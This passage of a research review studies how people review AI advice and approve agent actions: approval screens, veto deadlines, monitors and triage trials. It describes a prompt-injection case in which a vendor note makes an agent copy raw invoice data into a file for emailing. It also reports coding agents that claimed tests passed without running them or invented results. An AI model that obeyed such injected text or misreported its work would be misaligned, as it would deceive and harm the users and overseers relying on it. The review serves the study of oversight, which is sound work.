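These devices reduced over-reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people also accepted less of the correct advice, and Kornowicz reports that overall performance was no better than when people got an ordinary recommendation and explanation. This pattern is consistent with reviewers becoming more willing to reject advice (a fall in c) without getting better at telling right advice from wrong (a rise in d′). Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people performed best in the conditions they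 liked and trusted least, which will make such designs hard to keep in use.

Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2025 study of language models by Jessica Bo and colleagues, in which several interventions reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. In the dermatology trial, judging each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction also did not significantly improve accuracy.

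A lower c, meaning a greater readiness to veto, can still be worth having where wrong approvals do far more harm than needless vetoes. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives a reviewer no new information about the case, but it can preserve an independent opinion, so that a disagreement with the AI becomes a reason to look again. This helps only if the reviewer's unaided opinion is worth something. A night-shift colleague who can only guess would just be comparing that guess with the AI's answer.

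Asking reviewers for their own verdict first also takes roughly as long as an unaided decision. Kornowicz's participants needed about 41 seconds to estimate an income without help, and judging from raw logs whether to isolate a server would take far longer. A quicker version would ask the reviewer for a fact instead of a verdict before showing the alert, such as whether any administrator is abroad this week. She could answer from the calendar in seconds, and the question would bring to mind the one thing the three-sentence explanation leaves out. But it would catch only the errors its designers had anticipated.

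## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most people in the trials so far judged an answer. The evidence that a mole was harmless or a car overpriced was in the photograph or the listing, even if they missed it. An AI agent, however, carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, email or a command line. When it asks a reviewer to approve its next step, that step may be harmful only because of something the agent did earlier.

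### What an approval prompt leaves out

The program that runs an agent's commands, known as the harness, usually pauses before a step with outside consequences and asks the user to allow or deny it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little the prompt may reveal. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One vendor's note contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the email tool, trusts the auditor and sees an ordinary file name. The request is forbidden only because of the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier.

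An approver can also miss harm within a single step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A defender AI could create the same problem without an attacker's help. Suppose it isolated the company's main payment server an hour ago, and an automatic backup moved all payments to the invoicing server. It now sends an alert to the engineer's phone, proposing to isolate the invoicing server. The alert looks the same as it would on any other night, and its explanation may be entirely true, but approving the proposal would stop all payments.

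### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an agent proposed. Each person used one of four screens for 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the actions broke restrictions the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some took the agent 12 steps.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the outcome. It quoted the user's restriction and described, just above the buttons, what the pending action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example,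 it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind this description. The screen never labelled an action a violation.

The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
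| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Here, d′ rose with each addition and c fell, whereas in most trials of prose rationales d′ hardly changed and c rose. Reviewers with more evidence vetoed more often, and most of their extra vetoes stopped unsafe actions. They also understood the situation better, answering 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, compared with 57.1% with the short description.

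The fall in c is better established than the rise in d′. If all the decisions were independent, the difference between the first and last screens would be about four standard errors for c but just under two for d′. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true uncertainty is larger. The evidence certainly seems to have made people warier, and probably made them better judges too.

Wariness was appropriate in this experiment because half of the actions were unsafe. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers who behaved like the short-description group would stop four or five of them and block about 80 legitimate requests, while reviewers who behaved like the ledger group would stop seven or eight and block about 140. If reviewers adjusted to violations being rare, the ledger group's higher d′ would help considerably. Assuming again that a wrong approval is 20 times as harmful as a needless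 veto, the best possible threshold would remove about 12% of the harm of approving everything at the short-description group's d′ of 1.26, and about 31% at the ledger group's 1.77.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% with the full log to 24.2% when the facts were organised into a ledger, but after statistical adjustment the interval for this difference ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, which includes no effect. Reviewers decided a few seconds faster with the ledger, so it probably made verification easier. Both the full log and the ledger required much more mental effort than the short description.

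The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain through several intermediate files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses these chains too much, and suggest showing the derivation step by step. Their analysis was not preregistered, each screen had only 20 users, and the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media.

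The statements on the ledger were also always correct. In real use, software would have to work them out, and the researchers tested such a monitor separately. It tracked which files the agent had derived from which others. It caught 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 permitted ones. This gives a d′ of about 3.0, far higher than any group of reviewers achieved, although the monitor's test cases were different and scripted. When the monitor could block actions on its own, the share of attack runs in which one agent caused unauthorised effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104.

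Hossain and colleagues would have the monitor decide clear cases and people review those where its records are incomplete. With part of the log missing, the monitor detected only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of runs in which legitimate work was completed to 76.7%. They also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the over-reliance that summaries are meant to prevent, and they recommend testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

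### The agent's account and the independent record

The facts in the ledger came from a recorder that logged the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of its work. Many reviewers have only the description. For example, a developer may give a coding agent a task, do something else, and return to a message in which the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied how well such messages match the work. They analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, comparing the agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its actions in each session. The harness, not the agent, writes this log.

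On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. This is partly unavoidable in a summary, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a reviewer who reads only the report depends on the agent to have mentioned the right actions.

When an agent had followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report matched the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. The measure compares only types of action, such as reading or writing, so it can't establish that a particular report was false. Some reports clearly were false, though. For example, one agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them.

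The study can't show how often this happens. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found that the log did not support 63 of the 99 claims, but the model had judged 37 of those 63 to be supported. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The share of unsupported claims among the 99 is not a fair estimate of the overall rate either, because the researchers had picked claims from each type of verdict.

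Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. People post about unusual disasters, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, but they do apply to the sessions where a reviewer most needs an accurate account.

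A good display can make an agent's account more convincing without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, a user believed the agent's text, which listed three items added to a food order, although the cart held only two. In the second, which tested several summaries of the agent's work, people often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". If an agent's reports tend to describe its plan rather than what it did, judging them by whether the steps sound logical is a poor test.

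For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unmet or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked everything to screenshots. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, about 40 seconds less than with the old display. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct decisions out of 48.

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch any more errors. The two additional correct decisions came from accepting right answers. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display, rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the true rise could be much smaller.

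The check marks are a likely reason. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the screen showed a green check mark. Hossain and colleagues instead linked their summary to recorded actions. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their results, but a reviewer should want to know where each item on the screen comes from.

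| On the screen | Where it comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the work | The agent | Leaves out most actions and may report checks that never happened |
| Command awaiting approval | The harness | Does not show what the command will change |
| Log of earlier actions | The harness or a separate recorder | The reviewer must work out which entries matter |
| List of changed files | The file system | Does not show whether the user wanted the changes |

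A defender AI has the same sources. If it copies the login record into the alert, the engineer has to trust the copy, so a link to the original is safer.

### Habitual approval

Even a well-designed approval screen doesn't help reviewers who have stopped reading it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about approval prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

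About three-quarters of respondents checked requests more closely when the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is sensible when the danger is visible in the command, but it would not help with report.csv, because sending a file to an approved recipient looks harmless.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. They connect this with approval fatigue, but people could approve that many whether they reviewed carefully or not at all. If one request in 100 were unsafe, the group given the short description in Hossain and colleagues' trial would have approved about 91% of requests, and a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%.

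The consequences of not reading are easier to see in the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, and some cases involved both. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since people have little reason to read uninformative prompts.

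One remedy is to have people set rules in advance, so that they decide once instead of hundreds of times. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

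People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the seven excessive actions on average, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with the AI model. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

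It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved so readily. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or they may have seen a prompt triggered by their own rule as a formality. Yan also stopped assigning people at random partway through and added extra participants only to the rules group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, because Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't require it. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it.

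In the group with the AI model, the weakness was instead in the participants' review. The model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, but they approved 46.1% of them.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval later, when the reviewer has more information. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user reviews one list of the files the agent actually changed, instead of approving a series of commands whose effects are unknown. The agent can inspect the effects too. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so only the user's final review could have stopped it.

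This works for files because the computer can keep the old version. Some effects are permanent, such as an agent reading a password, so YoloFS asks before allowing access to sensitive files. Isolating a server is partly reversible. The engineer can reconnect it, but she can't recover the orders customers failed to place in the meantime.

### Studies of security analysts

The people most like the engineer in the example are analysts in security operations centres, who sort alerts into real attacks and false alarms. Few controlled studies have tested how machine-written explanations affect their decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how displays of an AI's reliability affect analysts, particularly where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

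The best available evidence is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdict on each email and could open a short written justification. A third worked through the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know this.

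The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono created some. Each analyst's set included a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and a harmless one it appeared to have flagged. For the malicious emails, Bono used justifications from similar but harmless emails.

The table compares analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with those who worked alone. "Overruled" means an analyst reached the opposite conclusion to the agent, whether or not they had seen its verdict. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published percentages.

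| Agent's verdict | Analysts | Wrong verdicts overruled | Right verdicts overruled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Working alone | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Harmless | With the agent | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Malicious | Working alone | 52% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Malicious | With the agent | 46% | 12% | 1.07 | 0.64 |

When the agent cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working alone. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless emails. Their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones (d′) hardly changed, but their reluctance to flag an email (c) rose steeply despite their professional training, just as c rose for the used-car buyers.

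The shift may still have been sensible. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, and paid them partly by a score that gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. With those incentives, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.18 is about 1.3, so the analysts were still more suspicious than they should have been to maximize their score. In 1,000 emails the agent had judged harmless, including 50 attacks, seeing its verdicts would prevent about 200 false alarms and let through about 14 more attacks. That does more harm than good only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which it easily could be in a real company.

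Bono concludes that analysts add very little protection by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and recommends that they skip them. Yet analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had missed, all of which would get through without a review. The stronger argument for skipping these emails is that catching 27 of the 50 attacks would mean reading all 1,000 emails and wrongly flagging about 130.

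When the agent flagged an email as malicious, its verdict had no statistically detectable effect on analysts' decisions, and they spent more time on the malicious emails than analysts working alone did. Bono takes this as evidence that they were not automatically approving the agent's warnings. A defender AI that proposes isolating a server is also giving a warning, so this result is somewhat reassuring for the engineer. But each analyst saw only one false warning, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss. About half of the analysts judged that email malicious, whether or not they had the agent.

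The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone. The borrowed justifications also contained no obvious contradictions, so analysts had little chance of catching the agent through its text. The analysts were sorting emails, not deciding whether to approve an action.

The other experiments with security tasks are small. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation with 24 participants, half of them security analysts. One of its measures, how often people changed their first judgement after reading an explanation, shows that the text influenced them but not whether it improved their decisions. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested explanations of network alerts on 13 people, only one of whom had experience in detecting intrusions.

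Fieldwork gives a better picture of how analysts might use such tools. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a project in a security operations centre, where researchers built an assistant that gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts made the final decision. They divided the work this way because analysts spent much of their time looking up the same kinds of information, and because the decision often depended on local knowledge. Analysts chose whether to use the assistant, so the project can't show whether it made their judgements more accurate.

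Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. For future research, the paper proposes giving senior and junior analysts alerts under time pressure, with and without an AI's help, and varying whether they see the AI's reasoning, sources or confidence.

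## Reviewing within a short veto window

The reviewers in the trial by Hossain and colleagues had no deadline, and half of them needed more than 33 seconds to judge an action with the ledger in front of them. The engineer has ninety seconds, but her countdown starts when the defender AI sends the alert, whether or not she has seen it.

A company can't simply make the window longer, because an intruder can keep working while the system waits for the engineer. Extra time would help her recognize a false alarm, but if the alarm is real, an intruder on the invoicing server could use that time to copy customer records, steal more passwords or start encrypting files.

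### Where the seconds go

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that companies separately measure how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover from an AI agent and how long they take to be competently in control, and record what the agent does in the meantime. For a veto, the person's time consists of noticing the alert, reading it, checking it and acting on it.

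Suppose the engineer takes 40 seconds to hear the phone, find it and unlock it. The three sentences are about 45 words long and take about 11 seconds to read. Finding and pressing the right button takes another 9. That leaves 30 seconds of the 90-second window to check the login record and the administrator's calendar. If she takes 60 seconds to get to the phone and unlock it, she has 10 seconds left to check, and if she takes 70, she has none.

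These times are invented, but with almost any realistic times, a shorter window would reduce checking first. She has to notice the alert and press something to veto it, and the text is short and already on the screen. Checking takes the longest and is the easiest step to skip, so as the window shrinks, her decision depends more and more on the system's own rationale. This is an inference, because the experiments below measured how fast people decided and how often they followed the AI, but not which steps they skipped.

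### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by matching symptoms to a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice, which people could check against the rules.

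In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown for each alien and some without. When the countdown reached zero, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. The table shows each measure without the countdown and then with it. "Flawed" advice recommended either a wrong medicine or an inferior one, which earned half marks.

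| Help | Time per alien | Accuracy | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s → 44 s | 66% → 51% | n/a |
| AI's answer shown from the start | 76 s → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 79 s → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's answer from the start, the countdown made them follow flawed advice much more often (p = 0.008). Their accuracy fell by only three points, partly because most of the advice was good and choosing an inferior medicine still earned something.

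Some of the extra deference was probably sensible. People without the AI lost 15 points under the countdown, so the AI's help was worth about 23 points with the countdown and 11 without it. When a deadline worsens a person's judgement, the AI's answer becomes relatively more valuable, but the person also becomes less able to catch its mistakes.

The explanations in this task were also easy to check, and in the maze experiments easy-to-check explanations helped people resist wrong advice. But half of the flawed recommendations would have passed a quick check, because the medicine was acceptable and only comparing it with the alternatives would have revealed a better one. Similarly, the engineer might have time to confirm that there is an intruder but not to consider whether locking one account would be enough.

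In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. They followed flawed advice 51% of the time without the countdown and 56% of the time with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with the countdown kept up the faster pace after it was removed, which may have hidden its effect. On-call engineers might likewise carry habits from urgent alerts over to alerts that leave plenty of time.

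A second trial combined a deadline with written explanations. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Some saw no explanation, some saw highlighted words, and some read ChatGPT's written justification of the AI's verdict. Every participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer, another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds.

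The time limit lowered accuracy (p < 0.05). Among people who saw either kind of explanation, it was also associated with less adoption of right advice and more adoption of wrong advice. Haduong and Smith describe this as heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But heavier reliance alone would have increased adoption of right advice too. The pattern is consistent with a lower d′, though the evidence is weak because time pressure was not a significant predictor of either adoption measure on its own.

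Without time pressure, the ChatGPT text seemed to help people on both measures, but the time limit cancelled that benefit. People also rushed more than they had to, averaging 20 seconds under the 30-second limit, compared with about 30 seconds without it. The task may exaggerate the problem, because people can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones even with unlimited time and have little to check the text against.

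Specialists show a milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of the assessments with AI, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell.

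The time limit didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts' estimates moved further towards the AI's. The reversals made up seven percent of 560 assessments, or about 39, so the comparison of error sizes is based on roughly 20 cases with the limit and 20 without. The AI also reduced the damage the time limit did to overall performance, as it had for the alien puzzles. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

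### People who decide early

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians watched simulated cases of badly injured children and decided, against a countdown, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The deadline did not stop them from answering. In some cases the screen only collected the findings as a voice read them out. In others it also gave a recommendation at the end, which was right three times out of four.

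The clinicians ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions. They stayed within the limit by deciding with less information. About half of their first answers came before the voice had reported any physical examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to include a recommendation, they had finished and moved on before it appeared.

Clinicians who had already chosen an answer rarely changed it. Of the 31 correct answers they had chosen before a wrong recommendation appeared, they changed two to match it. When they had not yet answered, they followed the wrong recommendation in six of twelve cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that forming a view from the facts first gives some protection. However, clinicians also kept 51 wrong answers after the screen showed them the right one.

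Clinicians' decisions were correct more often with the AI's findings and a recommendation than with no AI (p = 0.01), while the findings alone made no significant difference. The recommendation may explain only part of the improvement, because final answers that clinicians chose before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when no recommendation was coming. Some of that gap, but probably not all of it, arises because clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer were not counted among those who answered early.

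### Whether extra seconds help

A longer window may help people reject wrong advice, but two earlier studies described by Mastrianni and colleagues show that its effect depends on what people see first. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer first, and those with more time were more likely to abandon it for the AI's. In both studies, extra time seems to have helped people move away from the answer they started with. An alert shows the engineer the AI's answer first, so extra time should help her reject it when it is wrong.

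The evidence from people who chose their own pace is less clear-cut. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. They answered once alone and again after seeing advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 43% of cases.

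People who spent longer looking at the AI's advice switched more often. The estimated odds of switching were 13% higher for each doubling of that time, but the interval ran from a 3% fall to a 32% rise, so the link could be chance. There was stronger evidence that people who had spent longer on their own first answer were less likely to give it up. Neither result shows what effect extra time would have, because people who are unsure take longer and also change their minds more.

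In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, people who deliberated longer held on to their own correct answers more often, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice. They seem to have become more sceptical in general, which lowers c but need not raise d′. There were also signs that at higher stakes this pattern weakened and people leaned towards the AI even when it was wrong. In Haduong and Smith's trial, people under a payment rule that punished mistakes took 40% longer over their first answer but were hardly any more accurate.

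Longer windows should help most when reviewers can use the extra time to check another source, as an engineer could by opening the calendar. Someone reading hotel reviews learns little from spending another half minute on the same text.

### When nobody answers in time

What happens when the countdown ends can matter more than anything on the screen. To model this simply, let P be the probability that the reviewer finishes before the deadline, and let H and F be the shares of unsafe and legitimate actions, respectively, that a finished review vetoes.

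P is the share of reviews finished within the window, and H and F are the shares of unsafe and legitimate actions that reviewers reject in those reviews. Under a veto rule, an action goes ahead unless a reviewer rejects it in time, so the system stops P × H of unsafe actions and P × F of legitimate ones. Under an approval rule, unfinished reviews also stop actions, so the shares are 1 − P(1 − H) and 1 − P(1 − F).

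In the trial by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the ledger had an H of 75.8%, an F of 14.2% and a median time of 33.2 seconds. With a 33.2-second window, half of the reviews would finish, so P is 0.5.

| | Silence means consent | Silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped | 38% | 88% |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 7% | 57% |

This calculation uses reviews that had no deadline, so it illustrates the problem but does not predict how any real system would perform. It assumes that the reviewer sees the request as soon as it appears, that a review finished in time is as good as an unhurried one, and that a reviewer who runs out of time does nothing.

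The results from the clinicians and the hotel-review judges suggest that the last two assumptions are wrong because real people would speed up to finish in time, which raises P and probably lowers H. The first assumption is too optimistic. If the engineer notices only 60% of alerts soon enough to leave 33 seconds for review, P falls to 0.3, and silence-as-consent stops 23% of unsafe actions.

The model also assumes that reviewers finish unsafe and legitimate cases equally often. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people took about half as long over advice that matched their first opinion as over advice that contradicted it. If suspicious alerts take longer to review, unsafe cases will make up a disproportionate share of the unfinished reviews, and a rule that treats silence as consent will let them through.

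A short window can reverse the ranking of the approval screens. Reviewers who saw only a short description caught 45% of unsafe actions, far fewer than with the ledger, but their median time was 16.3 seconds. In a 33-second window, the short description would stop more unsafe actions than the ledger if at least 85% of its reviewers finished, which seems likely when the window is twice their median time. The ledger would be sure to stop more only if about 60% of its reviewers finished. This applies only if actions go ahead when the reviewer doesn't respond, since otherwise an unfinished review can't let an unsafe action through.

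A company can choose between the two defaults by asking what it would do with no reviewer, since it has no reviewer's decision when the countdown runs out. Let w again be the share of wrong recommendations, A the harm from a wrong approval and V the harm from a needless veto. Silence should count as consent when (1 − w)V is greater than wA. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, refusal is the better default only when a wrong approval does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless veto. The choice doesn't depend on the reviewers' skill or how often they finish, unless the unfinished cases have a higher error rate than average, in which case w should be that higher rate.

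A test machine and a hospital's patient records may therefore need opposite defaults for when no reviewer responds in time. If the default for patient records is refusal, the hospital has to accept that a real countermeasure may be blocked because nobody answered.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Waiting for a veto is itself a choice with a cost, since a real intruder does some harm, D, during the window. Under silence-as-consent, the wait is worthwhile, roughly, when

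P × [wHA − (1 − w)FV] > (1 − w)D

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by catching errors, minus the harm from her needless vetoes. The right side is the harm from delaying genuine countermeasures.

Take the ledger's figures again, with one recommendation in 100 wrong, and let V be the harm from never isolating the server. If a wrong approval is 20 times as harmful as a needless veto, waiting is worthwhile only if the intruder causes less than about 0.6% of V in harm during the window. Most intruders would presumably cause more, so the company should let the system act at once. If a wrong approval is 100 times as harmful, the limit rises to about 31%, and a short wait is easy to justify. Reviewers who knew that errors were rare would veto less readily than those in the trial, which would make waiting somewhat more attractive.

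A company can also reduce A by making an action easy to undo. If the engineer can reconnect the test machine in a minute, wrongly isolating it does almost no harm, and she can review the decision the next morning with the whole log and no time limit. This doesn't work for actions she can't undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control.

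*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into a rule with three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run without asking and are logged. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification and can be cancelled within perhaps 30 seconds. Irreversible or expensive actions wait for explicit approval. The tiers are sensible, but 30 seconds is shorter than the median time people needed with either the full log or the ledger. Most people given that window would probably cancel or ignore an action without examining its history, so the middle tier suits only actions whose mistakes the company could tolerate.

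*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states the requirement more strictly. The window must be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and if it can't be, the action should run within limits people set in advance instead of waiting in a queue. The paper suggests comparing the median review time with the window and tracking the queue length. The time within which 90% or 95% of reviews finish would be a better test than the median, since a window just above the median still leaves almost half of the reviews unfinished. Marusich and colleagues found that response times varied a great deal among people who read persuasive explanations, so the slowest reviews could take far longer than the typical one when explanations are shown.

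Attacks rarely produce a single alert, so alerts often queue for review. If three arrive together, each with a 90-second window and needing 33 seconds to review, the third review finishes nine seconds late even if the engineer starts immediately.

When neither default is acceptable, the defender AI could first take a smaller step, such as blocking the suspicious address or locking the administrator's account for ten minutes, and then ask about isolating the server. This would reduce D and allow a longer window. None of the trials in this report tested this approach.

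### What to show in a few seconds

Few display choices have been tested on people working against a clock, and the order of information has the most evidence. Under a countdown, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation took 14 seconds longer but followed flawed advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw it from the start (p = 0.04). Accuracy was about the same in both groups. In an exploratory analysis, answering first helped most on hard puzzles among people who tended to follow the AI, whose accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. People less inclined to follow the AI gained little and took longer.

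Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. A company could in principle identify which of its reviewers accept too readily and ask only those reviewers for their own judgement first. A good defender AI would make too few errors to measure this, so the company would have to plant some.

There is also some evidence on how long explanations take to read. In the model by Spillner and colleagues, people spent about 4 seconds on the AI's advice when it had no explanation, 7 or 8 with highlighted data, and 16 with a text that conveyed the same information. They were also far more likely to switch to the AI's answer after reading the text. Among people with no experience of AI, readers of the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.1), so they could barely tell good advice from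 bad.

Many people didn't read the explanations closely. In 45% of decisions they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and 87% of people missed an instruction, hidden in one of them, to pick the wrong answer. The AI had agreed with them on that question, so they had little reason to read on. An engineer who already suspects an intruder may also skim her alert.

The rest of this section is a proposal. The engineer's screen could first show the action and its effect ("disconnects invoicing; payments stop"), then the one fact most likely to change her mind, with a link to the original record. The defender AI could look up the administrator's travel dates and the list of approved backup providers before it sends the alert, because any lookup she does herself uses up part of her thirty seconds. Before any alert arrives, the company could decide the default for each server and how much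 evidence is needed to isolate it.

Perhaps the system should show no rationale when the reviewer can't check any of its claims before the deadline. Dropping the three sentences would give the engineer about 11 more seconds and remove the part of the screen that makes people agree without helping them judge. The system could save the text for the review afterwards, when she has time to test it. But no trial has compared veto screens with and without a rationale under a deadline. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, overall accuracy was slightly higher with generated text than without it, and a bare recommendation also makes people defer. A single sentence identifying the record to open may be better than either a full rationale or a bare recommendation.

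Another untested idea is an "I'm looking" button that would extend the window once without vetoing anything. Pressing it takes a second and commits the engineer to nothing, so she could use it on slight suspicion. It would also let the company distinguish an engineer who is checking from one who is asleep. The extension should have a limit, since it also gives the intruder more time.

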